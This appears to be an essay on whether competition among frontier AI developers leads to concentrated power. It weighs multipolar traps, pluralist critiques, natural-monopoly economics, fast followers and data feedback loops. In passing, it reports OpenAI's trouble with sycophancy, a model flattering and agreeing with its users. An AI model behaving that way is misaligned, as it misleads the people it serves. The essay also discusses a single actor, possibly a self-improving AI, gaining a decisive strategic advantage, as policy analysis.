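# Does Unchecked AI Competition End in Concentrated Power?

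## What do the two sides claim?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download and run.

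People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to restrain AI competition. Many who fear an AI disaster want governments or an international body to set limits for all developers, because they argue that rivalry pushes each developer to take risks it would avoid if it were alone. Pluralists think many independent AI developers and power centres are safer than central control, and they suspect that talk of dangerous races serves to justify such control. Defenders of the concentration reply agree with pluralists that concentrated power is a danger, but claim that unchecked AI competition would produce it anyway. If they are right, the choice is between accountable coordination, meaning joint limits on AI development under bodies that those affected can inspect, challenge and replace, and a concentration of power that nobody can hold to account.

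### The multipolar trap

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is the best-known statement of the fear of competition. It describes multipolar traps, in which competitors pursue the same goal and one gains an advantage by giving up something else that people value. The others must then give it up too or fall behind. Suppose two AI developers each test a new model for six months before release. One cuts its testing to three months and takes customers from the other, which then does the same. Neither is ahead any longer, both sell models tested for half as long, and either could cut again. A developer that went back to six months would lose customers, so neither can escape the trap on its own.

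Alexander says that spare resources, physical limits and coordination all hold such traps in check, but he expects new technology to weaken each of them. States can fall into the trap as easily as companies. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) describes both AI companies that may cut corners to be first and a race between America and China for powerful AI. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is less pessimistic. It argues that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and suggests that making them 95 per cent selfish would be enough to let niceness win. That may hold for neighbours, but it is less reassuring about companies whose investors expect them to win.

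If no competitor can escape the trap by acting alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds everyone, and someone has to enforce it. Alexander acknowledges the danger in a passage reproduced in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, where he describes the choice between liberty and authority as "a tradeoff between discoordination and tyranny", with Stalin as the risk of perfect coordination. In the religious imagery of his essay, he hopes to lift a better god to heaven, one strong enough to overrule every competitor and friendly to human beings.

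### The pluralist objection

Pluralists reject this move from a race to somebody who stands above it. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) lists the usual candidates for that role: the government, a "safety conscious" lab, or an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match human values. Whoever gets that role will hold the most powerful technology there is, and the argument from the trap gives no reason to trust them with it.

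Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that even a well-meant safety rule could concentrate power. He was responding to a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly a licence to develop them. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot guarantee that it will never be used for harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. Only the staff of the licensed companies could then retrain the model, study its inner workings and use it however they like. As models become more capable, this difference in access will matter more, and outsiders will try harder to close it through theft, bribery or getting jobs at the companies. The board that grants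 the licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard wants governments to regulate risky uses of AI and require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. He would leave development open so that experts in computer security and biological weapons everywhere could study the best models and defend against them. He points out that most people are not bad actors and would use the models to create and protect. But wide access still makes things worse if one attacker with a capable model can do damage that a thousand defenders cannot undo, and makes things better if defenders can find and repair weaknesses first. Howard's proposal rests on the view, which Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) set out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks of technology have historically come from the people who control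 it.

Another objection is that central control does not work. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) compare the leading AI companies to Soviet planners. They argue that these companies count it as progress when a system outperforms people without their help. This standard favours projects that put more money into the machine and involve fewer people, which gives a few engineers control over a great deal of capital. Their example is the language model GPT-3, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI, with a staff of about 150. They put the ratio of capital to staff at roughly that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. They also argue that such planners cannot know local conditions. In practice, Soviet officials had to leave many decisions to others, and where central planners did get their way, they tended to pursue a few crude metrics, with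 results such as giant cities in which nobody wanted to live.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. AI may weaken that argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how powerful AI could turn local know-how into records that others can own and let a central authority process far more information. Central control would then become more feasible and more efficient. Pluralists who accepted this could no longer count on central control to fail, but they could still object to it because of who holds the power and who can remove them. That objection becomes more urgent if central planning succeeds.

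In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, sees a path to a minimal world government in the plans of many people who worry about AI. One such plan is a "multinational AGI consortium" to build superintelligent AI. If it succeeded, it could become such a government without anyone having voted for it. To gauge trust in a single group controlling AI, Buterin ran nine polls across three platforms. He asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. Majorities preferred delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, and in seven of them by at least two to one.

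The samples were small, and Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, calls the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". A larger limitation is that Buterin did not offer open competition as an option, and a ten-year delay for everyone would itself need an enforcer. The polls are evidence that people distrust a monopolist, but not that they would prefer a race.

### What the pluralists concede

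None of these three texts defends an unrestrained race. Siddarth and colleagues write that if the West and China race to build AI, "this can only result in both degenerating into centralized control". Both sides want the same kind of AI, and both would put a technocratic elite in charge of it. The seven authors recommend leaving the race for what they call digital plurality, meaning technology that complements people's abilities, lets them take part in setting its goals, and grows out of many separate projects that build on one another. Their models include Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. But a country that took this advice while its rival kept racing would be back in the multipolar trap.

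Howard also describes a drift towards centralization that is already under way without regulation. Companies with full access to the best models use them to improve their data and training methods, which gives them better models still. Google has more data than anyone else, gains more from every user, and makes its own chips. He argues that licensing speeds up this process. In 2023 he could still think that outsiders might buy their way in, because he estimated that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, which most governments and any very large company could afford.

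Buterin expresses the frankest doubts. Opponents of a single global AI project mostly favour what he calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none grows far more powerful than the rest. He finds the idea interesting but worries that it is "an inherently unstable equilibrium". His worry comes from his experience with Ethereum. The network is safer when no one program runs on more than half of it, yet a program called Prysm once had a share above 70 per cent. The share fell below 45 per cent because people in the community set out to reduce it, and Buterin stresses that no automatic market process caused the drop. He adds that many other markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, which one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could.

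Buterin expects the balance to be even less stable with superintelligent AI. An AI that can improve its own design might pull ahead of the others very quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than people, nothing would be left to restore the balance. Even a stable balance would not satisfy him, because humans might live in it as pets. He prefers to speed up technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure software, that help people defend themselves without a central protector, and later to connect human minds more closely to machines. He was still arguing about decentralization and the risks of concentrated power in April 2026, when a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) paired him with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic.

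One network's experience with its own software is weak evidence about AI companies. But in this case, people who had designed a system to have many centres of power found that they had to keep intervening to preserve them.

### The concentration reply

The central thought is older than the present race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, considers a world in which a single state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead, for instance in AI, and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. A world authority that people had created beforehand, he suggests, might have shared the benefits more fairly. Applied to today's developers and spelled out in full, the reply has five premises:

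1. Scale favours the largest developer. More compute, data and customers bring better models and lower costs.
2. Leads compound. Whoever has the best model uses it, and the money it earns, to build the next one, so the gap to the others widens.
3. A large enough lead allows domination. Its holder could impose its will on the rest of the world, a position that writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage.
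4. Rivals cannot prevent it. They fail to catch up in time, and they fail to stop the leader by law, theft, alliance or force.
5. Coordination can remain accountable. The bodies that set limits on AI development will answer to the people whom those limits affect.

A pluralist may dispute any of these. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers several competing AIs the more probable outcome. He thinks that extra intelligence brings less than proportional returns, that physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and that the gaps between competitors are narrow. These are reasons to doubt that leads compound. They don't count against the claim that scale favours the largest developer, which could be true even if that developer stays only slightly ahead.

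### Three outcomes under one name

"Concentrated power" can mean that one firm dominates a market, that one actor dominates the world, or that a small group rules everyone else. Writers on both sides shift between these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms make most of its sales or own most of its inputs. A single dominant AI company would be the extreme case. It could charge high prices and neglect its customers, but it would still depend on courts, electricity suppliers and the state where it has its offices, and that state could fine it or break it up.

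A world dominated by one actor is usually called a singleton. Bostrom defines this as a world order with one "decision-making agency" at the top. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The definition covers a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. Bostrom worries that a bad singleton would bring down the whole civilization, because there would be no other states to overtake it, intervene, or give its people somewhere to go or a better example to copy.

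Rule by a small group means that few people make the decisions, however many firms or states there are. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discusses such a case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections go on, and voters, who are getting richer, choose whichever candidate offers the nicest benefits. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe. Buterin has a similar fear about surveillance. A dictator once needed many officials to watch a country, and some places stayed free because they were distant or overlooked, but AI could let an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, watch everyone. This could happen in two rival states at once, without a singleton. Conversely, a democratic singleton would put the whole world under one authority without a small group ruling it.

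Power could also end up with a few rulers rather than one or very many. Millidge distinguishes a singleton, or single ruler, from an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, and from a "fully diluted" world of almost endlessly many AIs. An oligopoly divides power among several AIs, but most people might have no more say than they would under a singleton.

### Which conclusion needs which premises

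| Conclusion | Premises from the list | What it needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| One firm dominates the market | Scale favours the largest developer (1); for lasting dominance, leads compound (2) | Customers who do not switch to cheaper or open-weight models |
| One actor dominates the world | A large enough lead allows domination (3); rivals cannot prevent it (4) | Some way of getting so far ahead, of which compounding (2) is the usual candidate; a leader willing to use its position |
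| A small group rules everyone else | None strictly | AI that replaces the officials, soldiers and workers whose refusal limits rulers today |
| Developers should therefore accept joint limits | Coordination can remain accountable (5), and whichever premises support the outcome to be avoided | Limits that do prevent that outcome, at a lower risk than the race |

A proof that frontier AI is a natural monopoly would only establish a conclusion about markets. Showing that the monopolist could dominate the world takes a separate argument about what a lead can do and why armies, governments and competitors could not resist it. World domination doesn't require a natural monopoly either. A laboratory with no advantage of scale might achieve it after a secret breakthrough, if the breakthrough were large enough and the others responded too slowly. And a ruling group can concentrate power in its own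 country without any lead over foreign rivals, so long as it no longer needs its population's cooperation.

Even if competition did end in concentrated power, a coordinating body might end there sooner, and showing that such a body can remain accountable doesn't show that it probably will. Pluralists can also reject the choice between leaving the market alone and putting one body in charge of it. Ethereum's community acted together to keep any one program from taking over, without putting one body in charge. AI developers and governments might also be able to act together to keep power dispersed, by supporting open-weight models or using competition law. A defender of the concentration reply could welcome this as one form of accountable coordination. The two sides would then disagree about whether scattered pressure is enough against an AI developer that is pulling ahead, or whether somebody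 needs the authority to make it stop.

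## Do training costs leave room for only one firm?

The argument that AI competition ends in concentrated power starts with the cost of training. A developer spends a large sum before it sells anything, and then very little on each answer its model gives. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs a cent to produce. A developer that sells a billion answers pays 11 cents for each, training included, while one that sells ten billion pays 2 cents. Average cost falls as output rises, which economists call economies of scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that general-purpose AI has economies of scale and that only a few companies can afford to train it.

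### The test for a natural monopoly

Lower costs give the largest firm an advantage, but smaller firms may survive it. Natural monopoly is a stricter idea. Write C(Q) for the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide Q into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Economists call such costs subadditive. According to *Economic Foundations*, a history of the theory, economists until the late 1970s used a simpler test that required average cost to fall over the whole range of demand. Costs that pass this test are always subadditive, since each of two small firms has a higher average cost than one large firm. But costs can also be subadditive without passing it. A firm that has grown a little past the size at which its average cost is lowest may still produce the same output for less than two firms could, because the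 second would have to pay the fixed costs again.

In the simplest model of an AI developer, training costs a fixed sum F and each unit of output costs c, so producing Q units costs F + cQ. Two developers splitting that output pay 2F + cQ in total, which is F more than one would pay. This holds whether F is a billion dollars or fifty dollars. Under this model, almost any software passes the test for a natural monopoly, including kinds that dozens of companies sell.

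The label matters in law because governments have often regulated natural monopolies instead of forcing them to compete. Crane (2024) expects AI to shift much of the economy from competition to regulation, with regulators setting goals for a company's AI, such as social welfare, instead of setting the company's prices as they once did. But lawyers disagree about when the label applies. McNish (2026) complains that strict theory turned natural monopoly into a "unicorn" that economists can describe but nobody finds in the real world, and proposes a five-part test for when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly.

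### Why rising costs might shrink the field

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied the theory to AI before ChatGPT existed. His *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) argues that training takes a lot of computing and answering a query takes little, so the average cost of a query falls as queries increase. He also concedes that software's fixed costs are "not all that high" next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so society loses less when two firms both pay them. That comparison no longer fits frontier models well. A $1 billion training run costs about as much as a power plant, and a power plant stays useful for decades, while a frontier model is surpassed within a year or so. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, a handout for a later interview, widens his claim to natural monopoly "or natural oligopoly", in which costs leave room for a few firms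 but not for many.

The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) add in *Concentrating Intelligence* that training costs keep growing. They divide a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training creates a general model from huge amounts of data, fine-tuning adapts it to a particular use for much less money, and running the model costs money each time it answers somebody. Since one model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, its developer spreads the cost of pre-training over many products as well as many customers. Over about 15 years, the compute that leading developers used to train their best models grew 4.1-fold a year. Chips became cheaper, so spending on this compute grew more slowly, at about 3.1-fold a year.

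If training costs triple every year and sales do not, the market can support fewer firms each year. Korinek and Vipra call this "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They think it was an important reason why larger companies took over much of the staff of three smaller AI developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired Inflection's founders and most of its employees and agreed to a $650 million licence. But sales may grow too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

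Korinek and Vipra's (2024) projections rest on shaky estimates. They put the cost of the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, but in a draft from earlier in 2024 they had put the figure for Gemini at $630 million. Both figures came from the research group Epoch AI. If spending kept growing 3.1-fold a year, a model in 2030 would cost about $350 billion based on the lower figure and $1.7 trillion based on the higher one. Korinek and Vipra mention trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade as a simple extrapolation, but they add that no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever.

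Recent history is also a reason to be cautious about predicting monopoly. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described the market as fiercely competitive and presented concentration as a future risk.

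### Room for five firms, or three, or one

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the cost of training a model can be huge in dollars but small relative to the market for it. They cite rough figures for OpenAI at the time of GPT-5: $1 billion to train the model, $5 billion to run it, and more than $10 billion in revenue. In their view, fixed costs of this size do not keep rivals out.

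On these figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion. Two firms would need $7 billion, because each would pay for training. The market therefore passes the formal test for a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib object that high fixed costs are not enough to create one. They point out that once a factory is full, a newcomer may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first owner can. But a trained model doesn't fill up like a factory. The owner can run copies of it on as many servers as the owner can rent, and a newcomer would also have to rent servers to serve the same customers.

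The argument about how many firms could stay in business is stronger. After running costs, $5 billion remains, enough to train five models. Five equal firms would each take in $2 billion, spend $1 billion running their model and $1 billion training it, and break even.

That sum depends on five firms charging as much as one. If their models are nearly identical, each can win the others' customers by charging slightly less. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it pushes the price down until it just covers running costs. Customers would then pay $5 billion for what used to cost them $10 billion, and nobody would earn back the cost of training. Goldstein and Salib describe the same outcome for two rival makers of ping-pong balls. An investor who foresees these losses won't finance a second developer. If several developers have already paid for training, they lose money until most of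 them merge or give up.

Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this in late 2024, when many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. They compare the market with the early years of online platforms. Many companies entered, attracted by the prospect of monopoly profits, and lost money for years until a shakeout left one or a few survivors earning those profits.

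Low prices are therefore weak evidence about how many developers will last. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for its model o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. They take this as a sign of healthy competition, but prices would also fall in a price war that later drove firms out of the market. Whether developers can recover their training costs at such prices matters more. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies run at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to heavy spending on research and growth. They doubt that earlier models lost money.

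A model by another French mathematician, Antoine Augustin Cournot, falls between stable prices and a price war. Each firm decides how much capacity to offer, for instance how many servers to rent, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. Suppose customers spend a total of S whatever the price, and buy more when it is lower. With n equal firms, 1/n of revenue remains after running costs, so each firm keeps S/n². A firm can stay in the market if this covers its fixed cost of training, F, so the market has room for at most √(S/F) firms. If S is $10 billion and F is $1 billion, the limit is three firms. With a fourth, each would keep only about $0.6 billion, which wouldn't cover training.

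These numbers change quickly if developers have costs beyond a single training run. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs before it. In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) class training data, compute purchases and all research and development as fixed costs. The table shows how many firms could break even if customers spend $10 billion a year.

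| Yearly fixed cost per firm | Prices stay at twice running costs | Firms compete on capacity | Price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| $2 billion | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $3 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row may be nearer the truth than the top one. For running costs, Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 Datacenter Dynamics report, whose headline put OpenAI's combined training and running costs for that year at up to $7 billion. If running the models accounted for $5 billion of this, as in their example, about $2 billion was left for training and experiments, and salaries may be an additional cost. Counting research can therefore reduce the market from five firms to two, even if the models and customers stay the same.

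A developer that expects its market to triple will spend money now on models it will sell later, so charging all its research against the current year's revenue makes the business look worse than it is. The larger number of firms could survive, provided the growth arrives and investors wait for it.

Two features of the market could let more firms survive than the table allows. The RAND study defines a natural monopoly as a market in which one firm can supply a homogeneous good at lower cost than several could, and Goldstein and Salib deny that AI models are homogeneous. Some people find the personality of Anthropic's Claude less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code and another at mathematics. Customers with such preferences would not all leave over a small difference in price. Korinek and Vipra treat the leading models as close substitutes because users who compared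 answers in November 2024 preferred the top model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7 per cent of the time. But the split could be nearly even either because users can hardly tell the models apart or because about half firmly prefer each one.

Developers can also draw on money from outside AI sales. Meta's main business is advertising, so it could give away its Llama models without harming that business. A government might fund a national developer that never breaks even. Such funding keeps rivals in the market, but if they give their models away, developers that depend on selling AI will find it harder to compete.

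### When costs grow with the market

Goldstein and Salib compare one training bill with one year's sales. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asks what happens as sales grow. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. In some industries, technology largely sets this cost. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, so when people buy more salt, there is room for more producers.

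In other industries, a firm can make its product more attractive by spending more on advertising or research. A larger market raises the reward for outspending rivals, because a small improvement wins more customers. Rivals have to match the spending or lose those customers, so the sunk cost rises with the size of the market, and the number of leading firms need not increase. Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in six countries. He found that larger markets tended to be less concentrated where firms advertised little, but he did not find that pattern where they advertised heavily.

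Frontier AI looks more like Sutton's second kind of industry. Developers use scaling laws to predict how much a model will improve with more training compute. Korinek and Vipra note that this predictability makes large investments less risky. It also gives a developer whose market has just doubled a good reason to spend more on its next model.

In the capacity model, if customers' spending rises from $10 billion to $40 billion while each developer's fixed cost stays at $1 billion, the number of firms that can break even rises from three to six. If fixed costs also rise fourfold, the number stays at three. Market growth alone therefore does not resolve Korinek and Vipra's worry. But Sutton's theory does not predict a single firm either, since three large firms could keep outspending one another indefinitely.

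His argument raises a problem for Goldstein and Salib's sketch of what AI without monopoly might look like. In their scenario, the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year by 2045, and four AI companies take in $10 trillion each. Competition pushes their prices down to little more than the cost of running the models, and each keeps about 1 per cent, or $100 billion. If that is what remains after running costs, it also has to pay for training and research. Four companies competing for $40 trillion in revenue would have strong reason to spend far more than $100 billion a year each on a better model. Once they did, they could not all survive on a 1 per cent margin. They would need higher prices, fewer rivals or an agreement to limit spending.

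How far such a contest goes depends on what customers will pay for a slightly better model. Goldstein and Salib point out that capability follows a power law: performance rises as a fixed power of training compute, and doubling it takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If doubling takes a thousand times more, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have about 79 per cent of the leader's performance. That may be plenty for summarising emails, and a cheap model would sell well. A company that wants an AI to finish a week of engineering work without a mistake might pay many times more for the remaining 21 per cent, and the developer that could offer it would have that market to itself until a competitor caught up.

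### How far behind is a fast follower?

Goldstein and Salib's main answer to high training costs is the fast follower. They say that the world's best model is enormously expensive to train, but that six months later a fast follower can cheaply train one that is "just as good". Their chief example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million.

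They also cite an estimate from Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. If railway track had become cheaper that quickly, they argue, a second railway could soon have competed with the first. The effect is large over several years, but it is too slow to explain a bargain after six months, when the cost would still be about 60 per cent of the original. It would have brought GPT-4's training cost down to roughly $16 million by the time of V3. DeepSeek reported a lower cost than that, but its figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. The second point helps the next follower but not a developer at the frontier, which has no published method to copy.

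A simple formula shows how budgets turn into delays. Effective compute combines the amount of computing in a training run with the efficiency of the methods, so that a developer doubles it by using twice as many chips or by needing half as many for the same result. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows G-fold every year, and a follower with equally good methods always has a share s of the leader's budget. The follower reaches the leader's present level after a lag of L years, when growth has made up for the smaller budget:

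s × Gᴸ = 1, so L = ln(1/s) / ln(G).

With 15-fold growth a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 10 months behind. The growth rates above, 4.1-fold in compute and 2.8-fold in efficiency, multiply to nearly 12-fold and give a lag of about 11 months. The lag depends only weakly on money. At 15-fold growth, a follower with half the leader's budget is 3 months behind, and one with a hundredth is 20 months behind. To be six months behind, a follower would need to spend about a quarter of what the leader is spending at the time, which is still a lot of money when the leader spends billions.

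The formula supports pluralists in one respect, since a follower's lag stays the same as long as its budget keeps pace with the leader's, however large the budgets become. But if the follower's budget is fixed while the leader's grows 3.1-fold a year, the lag grows by about 5 months every year. A follower that starts 10 months behind is 20 months behind after two years. Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely, which would require someone to keep raising the follower's budget nearly as fast as the leader raises its own.

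Secrecy also lengthens the lag. The calculation assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does. Korinek and Vipra report that most AI developers shared their findings about building models quite freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that competition then ended this. More compute accounts for a factor of 4.1 in the 15-fold yearly growth, and better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.7. If the follower learns those methods a year late and finds no substitutes, its lag rises from 10 months to about 16.

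A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap between two models. If progress slowed from 15-fold to 4-fold a year, the follower with a tenth of the budget would be 20 months behind instead of 10, even though its model would be no worse relative to the leader's.

A leader can charge high prices only until followers catch up, so the lag also determines whether it can pay for its next model. Goldstein and Salib think the present arrangement may be close to ideal, with about four companies at the frontier and the rest close behind. They draw on work by the 2025 Nobel laureates in economics Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argued that firms innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from success. In the $10 billion market, a developer that had the best model to itself for 10 months could earn about $4 billion after running costs, enough to cover a $1 billion training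 bill but not a $5 billion one. Faced with the larger bill, a leader would have to spend less, merge with a rival, or delay followers by keeping its methods secret for longer.

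## Do users, data and chips lock in a lead?

A developer may keep its customers even after competitors match its model. Those customers produce data that no competitor has, they may find switching inconvenient, and the developer may own chips or software that others need. If any of these advantages grows with the size of the business, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

### How a data loop tips a market

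Google Maps uses data from its drivers to predict traffic. More drivers make the predictions better, which attracts more drivers. The economists Hagiu and Wright use this example in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2023), which presents a theory of when customer data protects a firm from competitors. For an AI developer, more users would provide more data, which would improve the model and attract more users.

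Any of these steps can fail. Additional users must bring data that the developer is allowed to keep and can learn from, and a million similar recipe requests teach it very little. The data must improve the model more than data a rival could buy or generate. Customers must then notice the improvement and care enough to switch, even if the rival cuts its price.

Even if every step works, the loop may be too weak to tip the market. Suppose one developer has 10 per cent more users than its rival and collects 10 per cent more data, which makes its model 1 per cent better. If that improvement attracts 5 per cent more users, the lead in users halves each round. If it attracts 20 per cent more, the lead doubles each round until the rival has hardly any users left. Multiplying the responses at the three steps gives the factor by which the lead changes each round, which is 1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the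 first case and 1 × 0.1 × 20 = 2 in the second. The market tips only if this factor stays above one.

Firms can also start the loop by selling below cost. Hagiu and Wright model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price over many periods. Each firm's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value before any learning and N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market. The function f rises with N until the firm has learned all it can from customer data. If each firm pools what it learns from all its customers, the firm that wins one period also wins every later one.

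Even so, the firm with more data does not always win. In the model, the market goes to the firm whose product is worth more to customers over the whole future, with later periods counting for less. Suppose an incumbent's product has stopped improving and is worth $100 a year. An entrant's product is worth $80 in the first year, $90 in the second and $105 from then on. If each year counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the incumbent's product is worth $1,000 in total and the entrant's about $1,012. The entrant wins, though it has to charge at least $20 less than the incumbent in the first year and $10 less in the second. If investors are less patient and each year counts for 20 per cent less, the totals are $500 and $488, and the incumbent keeps the market.

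In the model, the losing firm pays nothing to stay in business, so it can wait for a chance to return. That assumption fits frontier AI badly, because an AI developer without customers can remain at the frontier only if it has outside funding for its next training run.

### Does user data still improve models?

Korinek and Vipra fear a shakeout in AI like the one among online platforms, driven by economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and users' inertia. They worry less about network effects in AI, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. They think data feedback is real but say that user data is "not the main source of quality gains". They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch is much less useful than the last.

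Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant". They argue that until late 2024, models improved mainly because developers trained them on more human text, but that the most important method is now reinforcement learning. A developer gives a model a hard problem whose answer is easy to check, for instance in mathematics, and lets it make many attempts. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. Progress depends on how many good problems and virtual environments the developer's engineers can build, which they can do without any customers. Goldstein and Salib also see OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, as a sign that too much training on user preferences makes models less useful.

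AI agents complicate this claim. An agent carries out a task in many steps, for instance by editing a program and running it. A record of its work therefore contains a problem, an attempt and often evidence of whether the attempt worked, which is what reinforcement learning needs. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a simple version of this process at the company behind the coding tool Cursor. Its autocomplete model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company retrained it on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats and their sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, but it didn't change its terms for business customers.

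Developers train on records of AI at work, or want to, so "irrelevant" is too strong a word for user data from coding tools. It is less clear how much these records improve a frontier model. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line within seconds, but nobody may know for months whether an agent designed a database well. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data may matter again as models learn more kinds of work. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's trade by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, but they ask whether that person would be a customer or a teacher paid by the developer. If developers can hire such teachers, a newcomer with money can get the data without first having customers.

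Rivals can also collect training data by using the leader's product. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to ban "industrial-scale distillation operations". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him as saying they let China build much better models than its number of chips would ordinarily allow. Anthropic would gain commercially from such a ban. But if he is right about the effect of distillation, a popular model produces valuable training data for its competitors as well as its owner, and the data loop helps followers keep up.

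### Why customers stay

A firm can also learn about each customer separately. Google's Nest thermostat adapts to the household that owns it, and an AI assistant could remember how a company writes its contracts. The longer customers stay, the more they would lose by starting again elsewhere. This kind of learning keeps old customers but gives new ones no reason to choose the firm with the most customers, so Hagiu and Wright don't count it as a network effect. In their model, this learning also earns the winning firm less than learning from all customers together. Customers who bought from the rival would help the rival learn to serve them better, giving them a good alternative later, so the winning firm has to charge a lower price to keep them.

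It is harder for a newcomer to compete when both kinds of learning operate together. A law firm that chooses an assistant today will find it hard to leave in three years, so it wants the one that will have improved most by then. It expects that to be the one other law firms choose. If everyone expects the same assistant to win, it can win because of that expectation. Hagiu and Wright think that Google's search engine probably benefits in this way, although anyone can switch to Bing for free. But they also say in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less.

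Customers can protect themselves by using several models. Goldstein and Salib think many may keep paying both Anthropic and OpenAI. They note that TikTok and YouTube exist despite Facebook's huge network, and that MySpace collapsed quickly once Facebook arrived. Korinek and Vipra put more weight on inertia, which they say makes it "vastly more difficult" to attract a competitor's users. A flat monthly fee discourages people from signing up with a second provider. Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several providers' models for one fee, and common standards for the interfaces companies' software uses to call a model.

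But inertia also weakens the data loop, because a developer with a slightly better model gains customers slowly if they rarely switch. One developer is most likely to take most of the market and keep it if customers switch easily at first but rarely later, as might happen once an assistant has years of their work to draw on.

### When one company owns several layers

Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the industry, from chips to models to applications. Google, for example, makes chips, trains models and puts them into Gmail. Such a company could refuse to supply a rival developer or cut it off from customers.

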